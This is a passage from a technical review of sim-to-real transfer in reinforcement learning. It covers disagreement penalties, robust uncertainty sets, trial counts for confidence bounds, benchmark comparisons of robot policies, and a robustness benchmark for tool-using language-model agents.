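If the penalty is always at least as large as the exact correction, the policy is provably safe in reality. The proof that disagreement can serve as such a penalty assumes that reality is close to the simulators' mixture and that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. The second assumption matters because deterministic simulators with the same wrong tyre model could all make the same wrong prediction, which would make the penalty zero for any λ.

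The researchers tested SPiDR on two robots, running five trials per policy on a fast remote-controlled car and ten on the four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal among obstacles. The Go1 had to follow speed commands without moving any joint into the outermost 25% of its range, where its legs might collide. SPiDR's policies stayed within the cost limit on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded the limit on both, even when they had met it in simulation. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the ordinary policies drove faster and often overshot the goal.

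SPiDR completed every trial on the Go1 without a fall. RAMU, an earlier algorithm for safe learning under uncertain dynamics, followed the commands in only 12% of trials (standard error 4.8 points) and fell in the rest. RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in a single simulator, and the researchers suggest that it fell mainly because of this lack of randomization. The comparison is therefore of little use for judging the value of the disagreement penalty.

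The simulated experiments are more informative on that point. In six tasks with different dynamics in training and testing, SPiDR met the cost limit every time and ordinary domain randomization never did. In the toy-car task whose training model lacked tyre forces, only SPiDR met the limit. This is probably because the simulators' predictions differ most in fast or unstable manoeuvres, where a model without tyre forces is also least accurate. In a pole-balancing task, the differences grew with the force of the action and peaked when the pole was nearly upright.

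A simpler precaution would be to train with a stricter cost limit. On the real car, the researchers lowered the limit to 7.5 and then to zero. Costs fell but stayed above the original limit, partly because the training algorithm couldn't find a policy with zero cost. A stricter limit applies equally in all situations, whereas the disagreement penalty falls mainly on the risky ones.

The extra computation is modest. Eight simulators were enough to stay within the cost limit in the three tasks where the researchers varied n, and using up to 32 added little to the training time. Choosing λ takes more effort. The recommended procedure starts with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, tries the most cautious policy on the real robot, and lowers λ until the real cost approaches the limit. These adjustments require real data, although the first deployment does not.

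SPiDR is pessimistic only about cost. Its reward objective is still the average over the simulators, so its reward forecast can be too high for the usual reasons. On the Go1, reward fell by a similar amount from simulation to reality for SPiDR and ordinary domain randomization.

### What pessimism costs

If the radius is too small, the lower bound is no longer guaranteed, and minimal pessimism is more vulnerable to this error than averaging. Suppose the operator uses a radius of 0.1 but the real machine has p = 0.8, which is 0.2 away from the unbreakable simulator. Minimal pessimism gives always-fast a score of 6.90, but its true return is 4.17. The averaged operator happens to give exactly 4.17. If working slowly earned 0.3 per step, for a return of 6, minimal pessimism would choose to work fast and lose 1.83, while the averaged operator would choose correctly. One radius that is too small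 can be enough to push the maximum above the true return, but the other sources may keep the average low enough.

A radius that is too large can make the agent too cautious. If the operator widens the radius for fast steps to 0.2, so that it covers every machine between her two simulators, always-fast scores 4.17 under minimal pessimism, so she works slowly. On an unbreakable machine she earns 8, while an agent trained on the plain average would have worked fast and earned 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that domain randomization can beat their method when the uncertainty set is based on inaccurate knowledge.

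They also suggest that a learner with no knowledge of the shift can set the radius to 1, the largest possible total variation distance, and still avoid severe drops in performance. This is doubtful. With a radius of 1, the bound is still valid, but the worst case after every action is the worst state, so the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The operator would always work fast, even on a machine with p = 0.1, where working fast returns 1.10 instead of 8.

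A lower bound can also be hard to compute. The worst case is easy to find in a small table, but *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that exact methods generally require solving a minimisation inside a maximisation, which takes a lot of computation. Many algorithms therefore approximate the objective and trade some performance under normal conditions for conservative guarantees.

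Training on the plain average can also produce a cautious policy, as the linear-quadratic example showed. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained over widely different dynamics may prefer actions that are safe across the whole range, and so behave conservatively even on a normal robot. The book recommends measuring the robot's parameters first and randomizing only over the remaining uncertainty.

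### Narrowing the sets with side information

Measurements can narrow an uncertainty set too. The operator who used a radius of 0.1 for both actions chose badly because she was unsure about slow steps. If she had a log of about 355 slow steps on the real machine with no breakdowns, she could be 95% confident that the breakdown probability is below 0.0084. That bound is low enough that she would choose to work slowly under minimal pessimism.

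Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, develop this idea for a single source and a limited log of target transitions. When the shift is large, a set centred on the source has to be wide to include the target. They centre the set on an estimate of the target instead, so that a smaller radius is enough. The estimate is the distribution that makes the logged transitions most likely, among those that fit what the engineer already knows about the relation between source and target. This side information can take four forms:

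- a limit on the distance between the two next-state distributions, for example from known limits on friction or payload;
- a limit on the difference in some average, such as mean velocity;
- a limit on how many times likelier any next state can be in the target than in the source;
- knowledge that only a few parameters differ, such as the strength of the motors.

They prove that the learned policy loses at most 4δ/(1 − γ)² in worst-case return over a set around the target, where δ is the largest total variation error of the estimate. At γ = 0.95, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires an error below 0.000625, so the bound mainly shows that the loss goes to zero as the estimate improves. The result for the fourth kind of side information, that only d_0 of the d parameters differ, is more useful. The radius needed after n samples per state and action then shrinks like √(d_0/n) instead of √(d/n).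 In a pole-balancing task where two of the four parameters are unknown, the same radius takes about half as many samples.

Awad and colleagues tested the method on six standard problems, including pole balancing. Adding side information led to better performance in the target than using the log alone, and the third kind helped most when the engineer had a separate limit for each next state. They also tried a set centred on the source and widened to include the target, which did poorly, as they had expected.

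In these experiments, however, the researchers calculated the limits from the target's true dynamics. The distance limit, for instance, was the exact distance between source and target for each state and action. The results show how much accurate side information helps, but an engineer would have to get those limits from calibration or more target data, and a limit that is too strict could exclude the true dynamics from the estimate.

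## How large the gap is when it is measured

To measure a policy's overestimate, engineers stop training the policy, run it in the training environments and in the target environment, and subtract its average return in the target from its average return in the training environments. To separate the causes, they also run it in fresh environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. The drop in average return from the training environments to the fresh ones is the selection term, and the drop from the fresh ones to the target is the shift term. Few experiments provide all three averages.

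### How many trials it takes

Simulated trials cost very little, so most of the uncertainty comes from the target. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality, which gave the margin for newly drawn simulators, applies to target episodes too. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed for a margin t at confidence 1 − δ is

n = ln(1/δ)/(2t²).

A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 2.996/0.005, or about 600, episodes. The engineers can then be 95% confident that the true return is no more than 0.05 below the average they observed. Halving the margin to 0.025 takes about 2,400 episodes. With the 30 trials of a typical robot experiment, the margin is 0.22.

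Showing that a forecast is badly wrong takes far fewer trials than confirming that one is accurate. The operator's forecast for always-fast is 5.19 too high out of a possible 20, or 0.26 after scaling. If her average on the real machine equals the true mean, 23 runs are enough to show that the forecast was too high. Doing 600 runs would hardly be practical, because every run ends with a broken machine.

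When each trial either succeeds or fails, exact binomial confidence limits are tighter than Hoeffding's for success rates near 0 or 1. For example, if all 59 of 59 trials succeed, the exact lower limit on the success rate is 95% at 95% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives only 84%.

Any such certificate covers only a policy that the team chose before the trials, and only under the conditions of those trials. For example, a certificate based on six hundred episodes on one robot does not cover the rest of the fleet.

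### Why training curves mislead

Taking the source score from the training curve can hide an overestimate, although it is convenient because the software already records the curve. A learning agent deliberately tries actions that it doesn't expect to be best, and a running average includes episodes from earlier, weaker policies. Both lower the source score and make the gap look smaller. Reporting the highest point of a noisy curve raises the score and can make the gap look larger.

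Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, used the robotics simulator Gazebo to train two policies to balance a pole on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. One policy trained with fixed parameters, and the other with masses, inertias and motor delays that varied by up to 10%. They then tested both policies on 1,000 episodes with randomized dynamics.

| Training | Return in training | Return in evaluation |
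|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 428 | 440 |
| Randomized parameters | 398 | 643 |

Subtracting the two columns would give the randomized policy an overestimate of −245. If the test episodes used the same ranges as training, as the description suggests, there was no shift to explain the difference. Selection can't explain it either, because it makes training scores too high. The most likely explanation is that the training figure includes exploration and early policies. The comparison relevant to transfer is under varied dynamics, where the randomized policy earned 46% more (643 against 440).

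Haridevan and colleagues also flew a trajectory-following policy on a physical quadrotor. Over nine flights, the quadrotor's position was off by 20 centimetres on average. They give no simulated error for the same trajectories, so the flights show that the policy works but not whether the simulator underestimated its error.

### Robots trained in simulation

Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, report matched success rates for a Franka arm with a camera on its wrist. They trained its policies either directly or by distillation. In the direct method, the policy learns from camera images by reinforcement learning. In distillation, a teacher policy that is given the exact positions of objects learns first, and the camera-based policy then learns to imitate it. Each real success rate in the table comes from 30 trials.

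| Task and method | Simulation | Real arm | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, direct | 82.4% | 66.7% | 15.7 |
| Peg insertion, distilled | 78.5% | 23.3% | 55.2 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, direct | 99.3% | 76.7% | 22.6 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, distilled | 93.6% | 30.0% | 63.6 |

All four policies used the same simulator and the same arm, but the overestimate was about three times as large for the distilled ones. The size of the gap therefore depends on what the policy does as well as on the simulator. This is consistent with the exact formula for errors in the dynamics, which weights each error by the policy's occupancy.

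The real success rates have standard errors of about 8 points, so the smallest of the four gaps could be mostly chance, but the two largest could not. Selecting the best-scoring policies probably contributes little to the gaps. For each of three training runs, the team kept the saved version of the policy with the best simulated score over 1,024 episodes, then chose among the three using five real trials each. Chance moves an average over that many episodes by only about a point, so picking the best version can't account for a gap of 16 points or more.

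That leaves shift, which has many possible sources. Marangola and colleagues changed some of them one at a time in simulation: the mass and size of objects, their starting positions, the camera's view, and sudden pushes. The distilled policies lost about 42% of their success under these changes, and the direct ones lost 14%. The distilled policies are clearly more fragile, but we can't tell from these tests which of the changes, if any, made them fail on the real arm.

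*Squint* (Almuzairee and Christensen, 2026) reports a much smaller gap for policies trained on eight tasks with the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm. Success averaged 96.1% in simulation and 91.3% in 80 real trials. The simulated figure is an average over five training runs per task, but the real trials used only the best run. The best runs should have scored above 96.1% in simulation, so the true overestimate for the deployed policies was probably larger than 4.8 points. Almuzairee and Christensen also deliberately made the real system differ from the simulated one, scaling down every action and tripling the control frequency so that the arm would move smoothly.

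When test conditions are unequal, measured performance can even be higher in the new environment than in training. In *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025), a grasping policy succeeded in 97.5% of real trials, while the teacher policy it learned from succeeded in 95.4% of simulated trials, which started from a wider and harder set of positions. Two other policies in the same experiment worked reasonably well in simulation but never succeeded on the real robot.

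### Whether simulation ranks policies correctly

A team can still use inflated scores to choose between policies if the scores rank the policies correctly. To check the ranking, *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran five policies on the same 45 layouts of household objects, with each policy trying each layout once in a simulated copy of an SO-101 workspace and once on the real arm.

| Policy | Simulation | Real arm | Overestimate (points) |
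|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the last two differ by a single real success, so another 45 trials could easily swap them. In 57 cases a policy succeeded on a layout in the simulator but failed on it in reality, and in 10 cases the reverse happened.

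Hickok used a separate set of episodes to choose among saved versions of the learned policies, so these gaps come almost entirely from the change in environment. Two known causes are that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock away, and that many of the larger objects were smaller in simulation than in reality.

None of the five policies was trained with reinforcement learning in this simulator. Four learned by imitating human demonstrations recorded there, and the fifth is a language model that writes code to control the arm and uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping. Imitation learning doesn't search for actions that the simulator wrongly rewards, so the ranking may be less reliable for policies trained to maximize the simulated score.

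The evidence is mixed on how well simulated results predict which policies do better on real robots. In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (2026), air-hockey policies kept their order, but a 5% lead in simulation became 140% more successes on the real table. In *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), two methods turned a screwdriver almost perfectly in simulation, but one of them transferred poorly. Success rates near 100% make policies hard to tell apart, which may be why small simulated leads can become large real ones. None of the methods transferred on a scissors task with one of the two robot hands. The researchers suspect the hand's motors and an inaccurate digital model of the scissors.

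Simulated scores can also help decide when to stop training. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning in simulation with real demonstrations, real success generally rose with simulated success during training, though not at every step. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports a more careful check. An evaluator who had not seen the simulated results tested four versions of a grasping policy in 250 real runs, and the results agreed well with those from 5,000 simulated episodes.

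#### Correlation is blind to optimism

Researchers often summarise such comparisons with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which Aljalbout and colleagues define as the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores across a set of policies. The coefficient is 0.90 for the five policies on the SO-101. Adding 30 points to every simulated score would not change it, so a high correlation is no evidence against an overestimate.

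The correlation also depends on the tasks and the simulator. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of success rates of 0.96 for general manipulation, but 0.74 with three precision tasks included. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that IsaacLab, a widely used simulator, had a correlation of 0.65 for pushing a T-shaped block and 0.24 for routing a rope, which bends in ways that are hard to simulate.

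#### When simulation is too pessimistic

Success rates can be lower in simulation than on a real robot. Hickok advises treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success, which holds for all five policies in the study but not for some policies in other papers. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies averaged 50% and 55% on a real arm but 41% and 43.5% in simulation. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, although the simulated results put all three policies in the correct order on both tasks. In the most extreme case, from *X2Real*, a policy put glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation.

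The policies in *GSWorld* and *X2Real* had trained only on real data, so the simulator was the unfamiliar environment, and it isn't surprising that they did worse there. The policies that Hickok tested had learned the tasks in simulation and did worse in reality. But training history doesn't explain every result. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), imitation policies scored slightly higher in a learned simulator than in the real world.

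### Wider ranges in a simulated target

Nobody knows exactly how conditions on a real robot differ from those in training, but the difference can be known when the target is simulated. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO learns only from its newest experience, SAC also reuses old experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it.

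The researchers trained each algorithm at five levels of randomization, from none to an "extensive" level at which masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times their standard values. They then tested the policies in two fixed sets of 15 environments. Masses were within 15% of standard in the first set and 15% to 30% away in the second, where other parameters such as friction and damping were also further from standard.

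Randomization helped all three algorithms on some tasks and hurt them on others, and no algorithm gained from it consistently more than the rest. Widening the training range often failed to help, even when the wider range included test environments that the narrower one had excluded. In one task, where a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge, policies trained with the narrowest randomization did well on the second test set, although all of it was outside their training range. Hamed and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off, since a wider range covers more dynamics but makes learning harder and leaves less experience for each part of the range.

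Training and testing used the same simulator, so these results can only be explained by known changes in its parameters, not by missing physics. The study compares policies' returns in the test environments but doesn't subtract them from returns on the training distribution. It therefore shows which policies transfer best, but not how large the overestimate is. It also reports only the best of several training runs, which makes an algorithm whose runs vary a lot look better than it typically is.

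### Games with generated levels

In video games with computer-generated levels, any overestimate comes from selection. In the classic experiments, reported in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin, and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and a gap was still visible at 16,000.

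*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended this to the 16 games of Procgen, with up to 100,000 training levels. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, the agents' return on the training levels also rose once the number of levels passed a threshold.

Mak and colleagues proved that the expected best average score over n environments never increases with n, so that rise can't come from a higher achievable score. The agents must have fallen short of the best policy for the smaller sets, and the variety of a larger set seems to have helped them learn. Training on more levels can therefore raise the return in new environments as well as reduce how much the training score overestimates it.

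In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed sets of recorded play from Procgen and other environments. Making the data more diverse, such as by including more levels, improved performance in new environments, but simply adding more data did not have the same effect.

### Language-model agents that use tools

*AgentRobustBench* measures a similar gap for language models that call software tools, such as a search function or a calendar. The researchers took 199 clean tasks from five existing benchmarks and changed them in 22 ways, each of which they matched to a failure that users had reported or other researchers had documented. This produced 3,522 altered tasks. They sorted the changes by the part of the decision process affected:

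- observation: typos in the request, or reworded requests and tool descriptions;
- action: extra tools that resemble the right one or share its name;
- reward: misleading information about which tool is cheap or fast;
- transition: a temporary error, such as a timeout, after the first call.

In tests of 21 models, changes to observations lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, changes to actions mostly by 10 to 20, transition errors by about 30 and misleading reward information by about 40. Larger models were more accurate without these disturbances but often lost as much accuracy with them. One model with 32 billion parameters lost 51 points to misleading reward information, while a version with 8 billion lost 43.

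The training experiment started from ToolRL, a public recipe that trains a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on 4,000 clean tasks. The researchers replaced the clean tasks with altered ones covering every category except transition and changed nothing else.

| | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy on all altered tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% |
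| Drop for observation (points) | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Drop for action | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Drop for reward | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Drop for transition | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Predicting performance on the altered tasks from accuracy on the clean tasks would overestimate it by 23 points for the first agent and 18 for the second. Randomized training did not measurably reduce accuracy on the clean tasks, though the margin of error with 199 tasks is about 6.5 points.

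The improvement on temporary errors is surprising, since neither agent had trained on any. The agent trained on clean tasks often gave up after an error and told the user to try again later. This accounted for 47% of its failures on these tasks, compared with 34% for the other agent, which also failed less often overall. Practice with confusing tools seems to have made the second agent more persistent. In a further test of how much robustness carries over between categories, training on altered observations and actions alone raised accuracy under misleading reward information from 18.8% to 23.0%, and adding reward changes to the training tasks raised it to 30.3%.

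Every altered task is a copy of a clean one, so the benchmark isolates shift and separates its components. The test tasks were not in the training set, so selection adds little. However, the benchmark can't show how much weight each alteration should get in real use. It injects a temporary error into every transition task, whereas a real service might fail on 5% of first calls. The first agent's 31.5-point drop would then lower its overall accuracy by only 1.6 points. For the agent trained on altered tasks, the average proxy would be its average score on tasks like those it trained on, which is presumably much lower than its clean accuracy of 64%.

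### What a little target data buys

Muratore and colleagues used real trials to choose the randomization itself in their 2020 work on Bayesian domain randomization. Instead of fixing the mean and variance of each simulator parameter by hand, they searched for the values that led to the best real return. Their algorithm

1. draws several settings of the means and variances at random, trains a policy under each, and tries those policies on the robot;
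2. fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the real return for any setting and how uncertain that prediction is;
3. picks the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, trains a policy there, tries it on the robot and adds the result to the data;
4. repeats the last two steps until the real return passes a threshold or the budget runs out, then trains a final policy at the setting that the model rates best.

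One study tested a Bayesian search for randomization settings on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and catching a ball in a cup with a robotic arm. For each method, it trained 20 policies and ran each five times on the hardware, for a total of 700 real trials. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the robots. On the pendulum, fixed randomization with randomly chosen settings succeeded in the median case, but its results varied far more than those of the Bayesian method. The search kept the average mass and length of the pendulum's parts within 10% of the manufacturer's values.

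Because the search uses only real return, it can find a good policy while leaving the simulated score as inflated as before. Muratore and colleagues don't report simulated returns to compare with the real ones, so the size of the overestimate is unknown. The search also reintroduces the optimizer's curse in the target environment, so the final policy needs new real trials to estimate its return.

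An engineer could instead use the real trials to measure the robot. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with wider randomization on a simulated pendulum whose mass and length were hidden from the learner. The learner initially guessed 1.0 for both, but the true values were 2.0 and 1.5. It could watch the target pendulum for up to 50 episodes of random movement, estimate both values, and then train either at the estimate or over a range around it. The returns below are for training at the estimate. They are negative because the task counts penalties, so returns closer to zero are better.

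| Episodes spent on measurement | Return in the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | −771 |
| 5 | about −420 |
| 10 | −344 |
| 50 | −337 |

Ten episodes brought nearly all of the improvement. With any measurements, randomizing around the estimate made the policy worse, and the widest range lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. Without measurements, randomizing over every plausible mass and length returned −749, hardly better than using the wrong guess, even though this range included the true pendulum. Rizvi and Tomar explain that one policy for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. A standard SAC policy also has no memory, so it couldn't identify the pendulum during an episode, which the guarantee by Chen and colleagues requires. The policy may also have needed more training to handle the wide range.

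The estimates remained fairly poor. After 50 episodes they were still 0.64 from the true values on average, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess, even though the return had levelled off after ten episodes. With noisier sensors, the return took nearly fifty episodes to level off.

The experiment tests only one kind of shift, wrong values for parameters that the simulator already has. It reports only returns in the target environment, so it shows how measurement affects the policy's return, but not how it affects the accuracy of the forecast. When Rizvi and Tomar moved the true pendulum further from the simulated one, to a mass of 2.5 and a length of 2.0, some randomization did help a learner with no measurements. They expect randomization to matter more on real robots, where loose gears, delays and contact forces cause errors that estimating mass and length cannot correct.
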